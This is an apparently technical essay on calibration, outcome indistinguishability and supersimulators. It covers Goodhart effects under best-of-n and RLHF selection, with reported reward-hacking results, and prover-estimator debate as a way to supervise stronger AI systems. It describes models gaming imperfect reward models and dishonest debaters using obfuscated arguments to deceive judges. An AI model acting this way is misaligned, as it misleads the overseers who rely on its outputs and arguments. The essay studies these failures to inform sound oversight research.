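### Why the counterexamples don't apply

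The polynomial lottery shows that for every predictor size, there is a target on which all predictors of that size fail. The supersimulator theorem fixes the target first and shows that some predictor size works for it. The two results are compatible because the lottery's target depends on the predictor's size: its key must be too long for the predictor but short enough for the tests.

Suppose that computing a lottery's results takes a billion gates, and that no smaller circuit predicts them noticeably better than chance. With k equal to 2, the outcome depends on the size of the predictor:

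| Predictor | Tests up to | Does a predictor of this size pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 gates | 100 million gates | Yes, with a score of 1/2 for every ticket |
| 1 million gates | 1 trillion gates | No, because the tests can compute the results and the predictor can't |
| 1 billion gates | 10^18 gates | Yes, by computing the results |

The bad sizes run from about 32,000 gates to a billion. A more complicated Nature can have several such ranges, for instance by using different lotteries for different kinds of ticket, each with a longer key than the last. But a range is bad only if some test in it has an advantage above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, each lottery would have to cover more than a fifth of all tickets, so there could be at most four. Other Natures might have more bad ranges, but the squared distance limits how many there can be.

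Dwork and Tankala mention a similar result for neural networks. The network with the lowest squared error among all networks of a given size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes.

The black-box lower bound of Chen and colleagues does not apply to supersimulators, because it covers only simulators that run tests from the class they have to fool. A supersimulator contains only the tests that led to earlier corrections, all smaller than itself, and never runs the much larger tests that it finally passes.

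### How large the bound is

For k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the largest possible size grows from n to n^100, then to n^10,000, and reaches n^(100^33), or n^(10^66), after 33 corrections. Dwork and Tankala use the looser bound n^(10^300). This is still polynomial in n, because the exponent doesn't depend on n or on the target. In practice the bound is useless, since any yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit of fewer than about 2^n gates. Records would have to be longer than about 10^303 bits for n^(10^300) to be smaller than 2^n. A supersimulator may still be small for a particular target, because the algorithm can stop after any round.

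Slower growth functions give more reasonable numbers. The table starts with 1,000 gates, leaves out small factors, and shows the largest size the predictor could reach.

| Tests may be as large as | Tolerance | Corrections at most | Size at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the predictor | 0.25 | 5 | 4 billion gates |
| 10 times the predictor | 0.1 | 33 | 4 × 10^46 gates |
| The predictor's size squared | 0.25 | 5 | 10^96 gates |
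| The predictor's size squared | 0.1 | 33 | a number with 26 billion digits |

Only the first row is feasible on a real computer, and a tolerance of 0.25 is very loose. The last row is also uninformative for records of 1,000 bits, because every yes-or-no function of such records has a circuit of at most about 10^301 gates.

Part of this growth is probably unavoidable. A test that is larger than the predictor can contain a copy of it and compute any score it needs, so it gains little from access to the predictor. Dwork and Tankala show that a supersimulator whose tests can be slightly larger than the predictor is close to calibrated, and even multicalibrated, once its scores are rounded. If the tests can be about q times larger than the predictor, the supersimulator also satisfies OI for tests that make q queries. The chain of clique-counting tests from the last section therefore applies to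 supersimulators too. If counting large cliques is as hard as it seems, s must be at least n to a power proportional to 1/ε for some targets.

The tolerance also has to stay fixed as records get longer. If it shrank like 1/n, the number of corrections would grow like n², and the bound would soon exceed 2^n. Dwork and Tankala partly overcome this limit with a second construction that yields two predictors, h and h′. The scores of h′ pass tests much larger than h, with an error that can shrink arbitrarily fast as h grows. The two predictors are close on average, so h passes the same tests, but with an error that stays constant. The construction needs at most 100 rounds to bring the mean squared difference between them to about 0.01 or less, or a typical difference of 0.1 per score.

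Supersimulators are useful in proofs even though their size can't be fixed in advance. Dwork and Tankala use them to determine which properties of a yes-or-no function an efficient algorithm can check from a few labelled examples. Up to a small error, these are the properties that depend only on the function's average on each piece of a partition computable by a small circuit. Their proof replaces the checking algorithm with a simpler imitation that must fool functions slightly larger than itself, which the ordinary regularity lemma can't guarantee.

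### Logical induction

A supersimulator passes tests whose size is at most one chosen power of its own. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, covers tests of every polynomial running time at once, but only in the limit.

The forecaster in this theory gives probabilities to mathematical statements, such as that a certain distant digit of π is 7, while a theorem prover slowly settles them. Each probability is the price at which traders can buy or sell a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The amounts a trader buys and sells must change continuously with the prices, and a trader is efficient if a polynomial-time program chooses its trades. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a forecaster that no efficient trader can exploit.

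This condition implies that the forecaster's probabilities converge, and that in the limit they are consistent with each other and with everything the theorem prover proves. If an efficient program lists only provable statements, the forecaster learns to give them probabilities near 1 as they appear on the list, even if finding the proofs takes far longer.

The construction resembles defensive forecasting. It pools the efficient traders, giving each a limited budget and each successive one a smaller weight, and looks for prices at which the pool can win almost nothing. On day n the pool contains only the first n traders on the list. The algorithm finds the prices by trying one combination after another, and it enforces the budgets by checking every way the open statements could turn out. Twenty open statements could turn out in about a million ways, and prices in steps of 1% allow about 10^40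 combinations, so the algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical. It also does more work each day than all the traders in its pool together, which makes it closer to the ordinary regularity lemma, where the simulator is larger than its tests.

The theory gives no useful rate of convergence either. Replacing the prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones would change any trader's total winnings by only a bounded amount, so the forecaster would still meet the definition. A trader far down the list can also win a great deal before the forecaster adapts to it. A supersimulator's size bound may be extremely large, but it applies to a particular record length and tolerance.

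### A small predictor can pass and still be wrong

Supersimulators show that a small evaluator can pass tests that use far more computing power than it has, which is encouraging for anyone who has to evaluate the work of a more powerful system. But the theorem proves only that such an evaluator exists. To build one with the algorithm, the auditor would have to search through tests much larger than the current predictor, which is a harder learning problem than the one that already makes rich classes of tests infeasible.

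The theorem also covers predictors that are badly wrong. In the lottery that takes a billion gates to compute, the predictor with 10,000 gates passes every test of up to 100 million gates, 10,000 times its own size, yet it is off by 1/2 on every ticket. When no circuit of polynomial size comes close to p*, the theorem still provides a polynomial-size predictor that passes tests much larger than itself, but that predictor can't be close to p*.

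## What happens when an optimizer searches for the predictor's errors?

All the guarantees so far apply to cases drawn from a fixed population, but a loan broker who searches for applicants the lender overrates changes which cases the lender sees. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

Goodhart's law has many exceptions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues applied increasing optimization pressure to simulated agents in small artificial worlds, using a reward that only partly matched the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In the rest, the strongest optimization did at least as well by the true reward as any weaker optimization.

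The definitions of calibration and OI largely determine when a predictor's scores remain accurate under selection. The bounds in the next three subsections are derived here from those definitions.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose the broker draws n applicants at random from the usual population and sends the lender the one with the highest score. The density ratio w(x) is how many times more often the lender sees an applicant with record x than it would without the broker. The bias is the average score of the applicants the broker sends, minus the fraction of them who repay. It equals

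bias = E[w(x) · (p(x) − y)],

where E still averages over ordinary applicants.

The density ratio never exceeds n, because the broker can send only an applicant who was among the n draws, and n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to include any given applicant. If the broker breaks ties at random, the density ratio also depends only on the score, so all applicants with score v have the same weight. If the predictor is exactly calibrated, a fraction v of them repay, so their errors cancel. This holds for every score, so the bias is zero for every n.

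On average, the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants then repays exactly as often as the score implies. Drawing more applicants raises the expected top score and therefore the actual repayment rate, so the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues sometimes observed can't happen here.

If the predictor has an expected calibration error of γ, selection can multiply the weight of each score's error by at most n, so the bias is at most nγ. Gopalan and Hu prove the lemma behind this step, that the expected calibration error is the largest value of E[b(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] over all functions b of the score with values between −1 and 1. The function w/n is one of these. The worst case comes close to the bound nγ. Suppose 0.1% of applicants have a score of 1 and none of them repays, while all other scores are exact. Then γ is only 0.001, but the highest scorer among 1,000 applicants is one of the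 0.1% with probability 63%. The bias is 0.63, and the bound is 1.

Developers of language models use a version of this called best-of-n. The model writes n answers to the same question, and a reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, picks the one it scores highest. The density ratio now depends on the question as well as the score, so calibration over all answers is no longer enough. Suppose half of the questions are hard and the top score is 0.5. Out of 100 answers to hard questions, 25 get the top score and 5 of those are correct. Out of 100 answers to easy questions, 75 get the top score and 45 of those are correct. In total, 50 of the 100 answers with the top score are correct, so that score is calibrated. But if n is large, nearly every question gets at least one answer with the top score. The chosen answers are then correct 20% of the time on hard questions and 60% on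 easy ones, an average of 40%, although their score is 0.5. Calibration within each kind of question would prevent this.

### Picking with knowledge of one's own

Suppose a broker privately ranks applicants using information that the score doesn't reflect, for example from most to least likely to default, and sends the top applicant out of n. The density ratio w is still at most n, so w/n lies between 0 and 1. The test that outputs 1 with probability w(x)/n when the outcome is 1, and otherwise outputs 0, has an advantage equal to the size of the bias divided by n. If this test belongs to a class for which the predictor satisfies OI with tolerance α, the bias is therefore at most nα.

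If F(x) is the fraction of applicants whom the broker ranks below x, and there are no ties, then w(x)/n is F(x) to the power n − 1. A circuit that computes the broker's ranking therefore needs few extra gates to compute the selection rule. A lender certified against all tests of up to a million gates is protected against any broker whose ranking takes slightly fewer gates, even if the broker spent years of computation finding that ranking. But protection against a broker who submits trial versions of an application to see how the score responds requires passing the query-access tests, and for some Natures only enormous predictors pass those.

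If the selection rule is outside the class, there is no bound. In the lottery with a secret key, where every ticket has a score of 1/2, suppose the operator draws n tickets and sells a losing one whenever there is one. The buyer wins only if all n tickets are winners, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the bias is 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ. This is 0.25 with two tickets and 0.499 with ten, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a score of 1/2. Because the bias is already large with two tickets, a low n gives little protection against someone who knows where the errors are.

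### What a bound costs

A lender who wants to hold the bias to 0.1 against the best of 1,000 needs nα to be at most 0.1, so α can be at most 0.0001. At that α, the audit-and-update algorithm may make up to 1/α², or 100 million, corrections. This is an upper bound for one construction, so it doesn't prove that the lender needs that many.

Larger steps already greatly reduce the number of corrections. The original algorithm changes scores by the test's advantage, which is tiny when the test concerns a rare kind of case. A best-of-n rule puts most of its weight on a small part of the population, and there the algorithm can safely change the scores by the full bias b instead of b/n. Each correction then lowers the mean squared distance from p* by at least b²/n, so there can be at most n/b² corrections.

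| Candidates per choice | Tolerance for a bias of 0.1 | Corrections at most, original steps | Corrections at most, larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0000001 | 10^14 | 100 million |

With 100,000 corrections, each using a selection rule of a million gates, the predictor has about 100 billion gates. Checking one selection rule that picks the best of 1,000 takes about 100,000 labelled cases, because only about 100 of them will resemble the ones the broker would pick. A supersimulator, which passes tests larger than itself, needs no less computation here. At this tolerance, Dwork and Tankala's argument allows about 33 million rounds, and the tests and the predictor grow polynomially in size in each round.

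### When the population changes and nobody is cheating

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of cases changes but the true probability for each record stays the same. Examples include a broker selecting the cases and a hospital using a model from a region with older patients. The usual remedy is to reweight the old data by an estimated density ratio between the two populations, which requires a new estimate for every new population.

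Kim, Kern and colleagues show in *Universal adaptability* that a multiaccurate predictor can estimate the average outcome in a new population, even if that population was unknown when the predictor was trained. If the predictor is multiaccurate on a class of density ratios, its estimate is about as good as reweighting with the best density ratio in that class. The extra error is at most the tolerance plus the average distance between that density ratio and the true one. The bound has no factor of n because the tolerance applies to the density ratios themselves, which can be as large as n.

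They tested this on two US health surveys linked to death records. In the first survey, 27.67% of adults died within 15 years, and in the second 17.57%, because the surveys sampled different mixes of people. They used data from the first to estimate the rate in the second, which gave these errors in percentage points:

| Method | All adults | Aged 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first survey's rate unchanged | 10.10 | 1.57 |
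| Reweight the first survey | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 6.03 |
| Random forest, corrected for multiaccuracy | 0.52 | 1.76 |

An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, had already removed most of the error, and the correction halved what was left. The correction helped most for the groups on which the forest did worst, such as young adults.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used survey data about voting and gradually exaggerated the difference between two populations. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when the shift followed a decision tree, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic regression. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) generalizes the theorem and bounds the error in terms of the distance between the density ratio and the nearest ratio that the class can express.

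The health surveys differ for reasons unrelated to the forest's mistakes. A broker who profits from those mistakes will look for density ratios that the class lacks, so these results are evidence about ordinary shifts but not much evidence about shifts chosen to exploit the mistakes.

### How reward models fail under pressure

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how an evaluator can be useful at first and then harmful. A generator produces three outputs:

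| Output | How often | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward mostly ranks ordinary outputs correctly, because it scores the good output above the mediocre one and the hack rarely appears. Under best-of-n selection, these numbers give the chosen output an average acceptability of 0.74 with one draw. This peaks at 0.84 with four draws, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with a hundred, when the hack is nearly always available. The average reward rises throughout. An audit that weights errors by their share of the population would count the hack's error as only 0.24 × 0.02 = 0.0048.

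Some errors don't change what an optimizer selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every reward is too high by the same constant, the scores are miscalibrated but best-of-n picks the same outputs as it would with correct rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection must eventually lower true quality, and gives a method for tuning selection to avoid the decline.

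In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers. They had a three-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers per question and used a reward model to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Questions | Best result at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
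|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The first column shows the reward model without the penalty. Since accuracy fell as n grew, answers with higher rewards must have been less likely to be right on some questions. Platt scaling can't fix that because it keeps the answers in the same order, so the correction has to use something other than the score.

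Yu and colleagues' penalty restricts the selection instead. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is large on unusual answers, so they subtracted that error from the reward. In the bounds above, this corresponds to keeping the optimizer away from answers with a high density ratio. On the mixed reasoning questions, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model, which suggests that including the reward model made the selection worse there at n = 512.

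Reinforcement learning can optimize much further than best-of-n because it changes the generator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge also makes errors, but a constant bias could not explain why its score fell while the cheap judge's rose.

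Scoring on a random subset of about half the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was a reliable target, reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points. The same problem can occur with legal questions. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on an imperfect reward lowered a model's accuracy on 320 unseen questions by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

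How far reinforcement learning moves a model can be measured by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the trained model's outputs, so the largest density ratio is at least e to the power of the KL divergence. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that the true score of a model trained against a fixed reward model collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. The largest density ratio there is at least 10^86, compared with at most 512 in the best-of-n experiments. For the bound nα to hold the bias to 0.1, the tolerance α would have to be about 10^−87 or smaller, which no audit could check.

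One can instead limit the KL divergence directly. A predictor's error lies between −1 and 1, so by a standard inequality a KL divergence of k changes the average error by at most √(2k). This bound holds even against someone with a secret key. But keeping the change below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005, which leaves an optimizer almost no room to improve anything. Rewards without an upper limit are more dangerous, because their errors can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the tail is heavy enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true quality. The reward models tested in the paper seemed not to have such errors.

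### Repairing one exploit at a time

The lender doesn't have to anticipate every selection rule. After discovering an exploit, the lender can collect outcomes for it, add it to the class as a new test and correct the predictor. The broker then looks for another exploit, so the two play a repeated game.

On a fixed population, this game can't go on forever. Suppose an exploit is a group that makes up a share m of the original population and whose scores are too high by e on average. The matching test has an advantage of m·e, and by the argument that shows the audit-and-update algorithm stops, each repair reduces the predictor's mean squared distance to p* by at least (m·e)². The lender therefore repairs exploits of this size at most 1/(m·e)² times. For a group with 1% of applicants and an error of 0.3, the limit is about 110,000 repairs, or about 1,100 if each repair lowers the group's scores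 by the full 0.3.

Even a broker with a much larger computer than the lender's runs out of exploits of a given size. This protects the lender better than any class of tests fixed in advance can, because the lender adds only the tests that turn out to matter.

However, a broker who can search more applicants can exploit errors on rarer groups. Someone who can search a million applicants for each one sent can use a group that makes up a millionth of the population. If the predictor's error on that group is 0.3, the bound allows 11 million repairs, even with full-size corrections.

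*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) turns this kind of game into a procedure for improving a model with outside help. Anyone may submit a group on which the model does badly, together with a better model for that group. Both can be as complicated as the submitter likes. If the group's share of the population times the improvement is at least ε on held-out data, the system uses the new model for that group from then on. Each accepted submission lowers the overall loss by about that product, so there can be at most 1/ε improvements of at least ε.

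The same held-out data can also check a very large number of submissions, even though the hunters adapt to earlier results. They learn only whether the system accepted each submission, and it accepts only a few, so relatively few sequences of results are possible. With a threshold of 0.05 (for example, an improvement of 0.2 on a quarter of the population), about 9 million labelled cases are enough to check a million submissions. At the end, either the model is close to the best possible or nobody has been able to show that it isn't.

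### What repeated repair depends on

Unlike a bounty hunter, who is paid to reveal an exploit, a broker is paid for keeping it quiet, so the lender sees only individual applicants and has to work out what they have in common. If the broker favours people who wrote "home repair" on the form, a decision tree will find the pattern once enough loans have failed. If the broker's rule depends on a secret key, the lender learns from each failure only that one applicant was a bad risk. The bound on the number of repairs to the predictor still holds, but the lender can't find the pattern needed to make the first one. Yu and colleagues make the related point that good answers are fairly easy to collect, while listing every way to fool a reward model is intractable.

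Repairs also need true outcomes. A loan's outcome takes years to arrive, and the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where real outcomes come slowly and only for work that someone allowed to proceed. Errors that make scores too low can therefore persist unnoticed. People often use a stronger evaluator instead of outcomes, as Yang and colleagues did, but that evaluator can have its own errors for the optimizer to find.

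The bound also assumes a fixed population and a fixed p*. Globus-Harris and colleagues name this as the main limit of their framework, which can only correct errors on the distribution that the labelled data come from. Changing the mix of applicants makes formerly rare groups common, which can undo much of the progress from earlier repairs. The problem is worse if the broker changes what a record means. Suppose 90% of people who write "home repair" repay, and the broker then tells weak applicants to write it too. The true probability for the same record falls, so the predictor is now far from the new p* and the count of possible repairs starts again.

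Wolf and colleagues tested repeated repair when the population changes. In each of four rounds, they trained a reward model on preferences between answers from the current language model, then trained the language model against it. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. The gap between the learned reward and the true score shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of over-optimization remained after four. The best results came from keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time. When they continued from the latest model, the language model had not recovered by the fourth round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero.

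Restarting may help partly because it limits how far the population drifts. Four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining error would eventually disappear. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect a worse outcome, in which the evaluator and model adapt to each other until they end up with the same blind spots.

If outcomes arrive promptly, the lender doesn't need a fixed population. In the lottery example, a forecasting method that corrects its past errors would lower its scores after the operator's first few tickets had all lost, and would soon give every ticket from this operator a score close to zero. It still could not identify the winning tickets, but its scores would be right on average and buyers would stop paying for the tickets. With five-year loans, the broker can exploit the lender for years before the first correction, then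 move on to another lender.

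## Can the stronger system itself supply the tests?

A lender who repairs one exploit at a time stays behind the broker, because the lender discovers each exploit only after loans have failed. The lender would do better to run a copy of the broker's search program and see which applicants the broker was about to send. A company that trains an AI system and has to judge its work has the equivalent of that copy. It can run the system as often as it likes, so it can use the system's own computing power to find the errors the system would exploit.

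In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras built on this idea in prover-estimator debate, a method of supervising AI systems. One system, the prover, defends an answer that people can't check themselves. Another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the steps of the prover's argument. The proof that the method works uses OI, with the prover supplying the tests.

### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

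The method is a variant of AI debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a hard question and a person judges. In the recursive form, one debater supports a claim with several subclaims, the opponent disputes one, and the first debater supports that one with smaller subclaims. This repeats until the judge can check the disputed subclaim directly. A false claim needs at least one false subclaim to support it, so an opponent who always disputes a false one eventually reaches one the judge can recognise as false. If every claim splits in two, 20 rounds are enough to find one false step among a million.

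Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if both debaters play perfectly and a circuit of s gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

However, the opponent has to know which subclaim is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with what it calls an obfuscated argument. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none above X. An opponent who could reliably identify the false half, round after round, could factor the number.

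Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this particular argument, because factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they had run debates between people about physics problems, and as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every question they studied. In their general recipe, a debater defending a false claim F picks a related statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these subclaims is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), and neither debater knows which. Splitting each subclaim the same way for 20 rounds gives about a million steps, one of them false.

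An honest opponent can then say only that there is a flaw somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either case. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or that are wrong only if many of their steps are wrong.

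### The rules and the payoffs

In prover-estimator debate, nobody has to find the flaw. Each round goes like this:

1. The prover supports the current claim with subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, and also says how the subclaims depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and bets that its probability is too low, too high or about right.

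In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover's payoff in a round is

stake × bet × (outcome − p),

where p is the probability the estimator gave the current claim one round earlier. The bet is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". To get the outcome, the protocol draws answers to the new subclaims at random from the estimator's probabilities and works out whether the claim follows from them (1) or not (0). A bet therefore pays if the estimator contradicts itself in the direction the prover named. In the last round the judge's verdict is the outcome. The stakes grow by a fixed factor every round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

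The protocol also tosses a coin weighted by the estimator's probability for the original claim, and gives the prover a small starting reward if the result matches the prover's answer.

Suppose a program has 100 functions in ten modules, and a crash shows that exactly one function has a bug, but neither system knows which one. The prover still claims that the program is correct because every module is correct. It then claims that the module it picked is correct because every function in that module is correct.

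| Step | Stake | Estimator's probabilities | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | The program is correct: 0 | 0 |
| First round | 0.01 | Each module is correct: 0.9 (exactly one isn't) | 0 |
| Second round | 0.1 | Each function in the chosen module is correct: 0.99 | 0 |
| Last round | 1 | The judge reads the chosen function | 0 |

In the second round, for instance, the prover may bet that 0.9 was too low for the module. Under the estimator's probabilities, all ten functions are correct 90% of the time, and the prover then gains 0.01. Otherwise it loses 0.09, so its average gain is zero. In the last round it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which also averages to zero. If the prover had admitted that the program has a bug, it would have received the starting reward of 0.001, so lying gained it less on average, even though the estimator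 didn't know where the bug was.

### An estimator built out of the prover

Suppose the prover wrote the program and knows that the bug is in function 37. It can claim that the program is correct, pick the right module and then function 37, and bet that 0.99 is too high. This earns 0.99, almost a thousand times the reward for honesty, so an estimator that spreads its doubt evenly fails badly.

But the estimator can run the prover. Over a large collection of programs, the modules the prover picks contain the bug far more often than one time in ten. The test "the prover picks this module, and it has a bug" therefore has a large advantage, and the estimator can use it to correct its probabilities for those modules. This is the audit-and-update algorithm again, with tests made from a few runs of the prover.

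The proof of the general case shows that the prover's bets earn almost nothing against an estimator that passes all such tests with a tolerance of δ:

- Anyone can compute the prover's payoff in a round by running it a few times, so the payoff is itself a test. Replacing the simulated answers to the subclaims with the true ones changes its average by less than δ.
- With true answers, the outcome is simply whether the current claim is true. The payoff then measures how well the prover's bet predicts the error in p.
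- The estimator gave p in the round before, when "pick this subclaim and bet this way" was also a test. The bet can therefore predict the error only to within δ.

Each round thus adds less than 2δ to the reward on average, and the rest is the starting reward. Since the estimator's coin is also nearly indistinguishable from the truth, the starting reward is proportional to how often the prover's answer is right.

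The estimator contains many copies of the prover, so it is larger than the tests it passes, as in the ordinary regularity lemma. This was a serious obstacle for the lender, because the broker had the larger computer. Here the evaluator only needs to run the system it is evaluating many times. The number of corrections doesn't depend on the number of possible provers, because the estimator has to deal with only one.

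Each correction in the construction compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, and finding those answers may take exponential time, so no one can carry the procedure out. The proof shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. In practice, a developer would have to train one on the results of debates, where the only information about the true answers comes from the judge's verdict in the last round.

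### What the theorems promise

Let n be the length of the question in bits, and suppose that a full argument has n^c steps, each simple enough for a person to check. The two main theorems have different conditions.

The completeness result applies when the prover can answer the question and every subclaim in its argument, and the argument is stable. An argument is stable here if changing the probabilities of its subclaims by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2. Under these conditions, an honest prover earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average on almost all questions, whatever the estimator does.

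Soundness says that lying doesn't pay, and it needs no stability. For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/n + η.

The prover is fixed first, and the estimator is built in response to that particular prover. If the prover later changes its tactics, its new choices are tests that the estimator was never built to pass, and the developer has to repair the estimator again. The proposed training scheme therefore updates the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly if it commits to a strategy chosen in light of the estimator's best response, the estimator gives that response, and stable arguments exist for nearly all questions.

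The guarantee holds on average over a fixed distribution of questions. Someone who can choose the questions could concentrate on the 4ε fraction of them on which the prover may be wrong, just as the broker concentrates on the applicants the lender overrates.

The payoffs are small, but much larger than in ordinary recursive debate with an opponent who has to guess where the flaw is. With n = 1,000 and an argument of n⁴ steps, that opponent finds a single flaw about once in a trillion debates. In prover-estimator debate, the payoffs for honesty and lying differ by about 1/1,000, so a few thousand debates start to give a usable training signal.

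The estimator's size is much less encouraging. It is of order q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per claim and d the number of rounds, and each gate may run the prover once. Since η has to be smaller than 1/n to matter, the size grows roughly as n³, so the estimator reduces computation only for arguments much longer than n³ steps. The factor 2^(2q) arises because the estimator writes out a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the theorem needs q to be of order c · (8/ε)^c. For n⁴ steps (c = 4) and ε = 1/8, which guarantees only that the prover is right more than half the time, q is about 67 million and 2^(2q) has 40 million digits. The estimator's computation is close to the prover's only in the sense that the ratio between them grows slowly with n.

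### Why honest arguments have to be stable

The stakes grow because a dishonest estimator can spread its errors thinly. Suppose a program is correct and the prover says so, but the estimator gives it a probability of 0. If the program has 1,000 modules of 1,000 functions each, the estimator can say that exactly one module has a bug, which makes it wrong by only 0.001 on each module and then by 0.000001 on each function. When the judge reads a function, the prover wins 0.000001. With the stakes from the earlier example, it would have received 0.001 from an honest estimator. The estimator therefore loses almost nothing by lying, while the prover loses nearly all of its reward for honesty.

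Raising the stakes by a factor of 1,000 per round instead of ten would fix this, but the starting reward would then be a billionth of the final stake and would hardly affect training.

Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence don't have this problem. Suppose a claim holds if at least 50 of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. To reject the claim, the estimator must undercount the supporting studies by at least 17. Even if it spreads that error evenly over the 66, it is wrong by at least 17/66, or about 26%, on some study. The prover can pick that study, so the error shrinks by a factor of only about four per round.

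Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras show how to make other arguments stable, using John von Neumann's idea for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They replace each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. If five pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when all five repeat the same source. More rounds of debate require many more pieces of evidence.

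The protocol then needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful. It rewards the prover for reporting what the votes imply, which is the right answer to the original question only if the evidence is independent. The judge can't establish independence by checking the pieces one at a time, and someone has to know where they came from. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that without the voting step, stability matters only for usefulness, because a prover with no stable argument earns little.

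### How much this changes

In a comment on that summary, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She considers the stability condition strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original report. Jacob Pfau replied that the result might still be news to most people who know about the problem, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. She said that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness, and that the hard part is recognising the honest ones among them.

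Irving agreed that the result doesn't settle whether debaters can usually find stable arguments for true answers. Only experiments can settle that, and he thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect the problem. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also expects that models will know some things for which no compact, stable argument exists.

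Another commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both have the same abilities, as when they are copies of one model, and that the estimator should also be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. He accepts that a stronger or very different prover could steer arguments in ways the estimator can't defend against. So a weak evaluator can't use the protocol to supervise a strong system without help from that system or an equally strong one.

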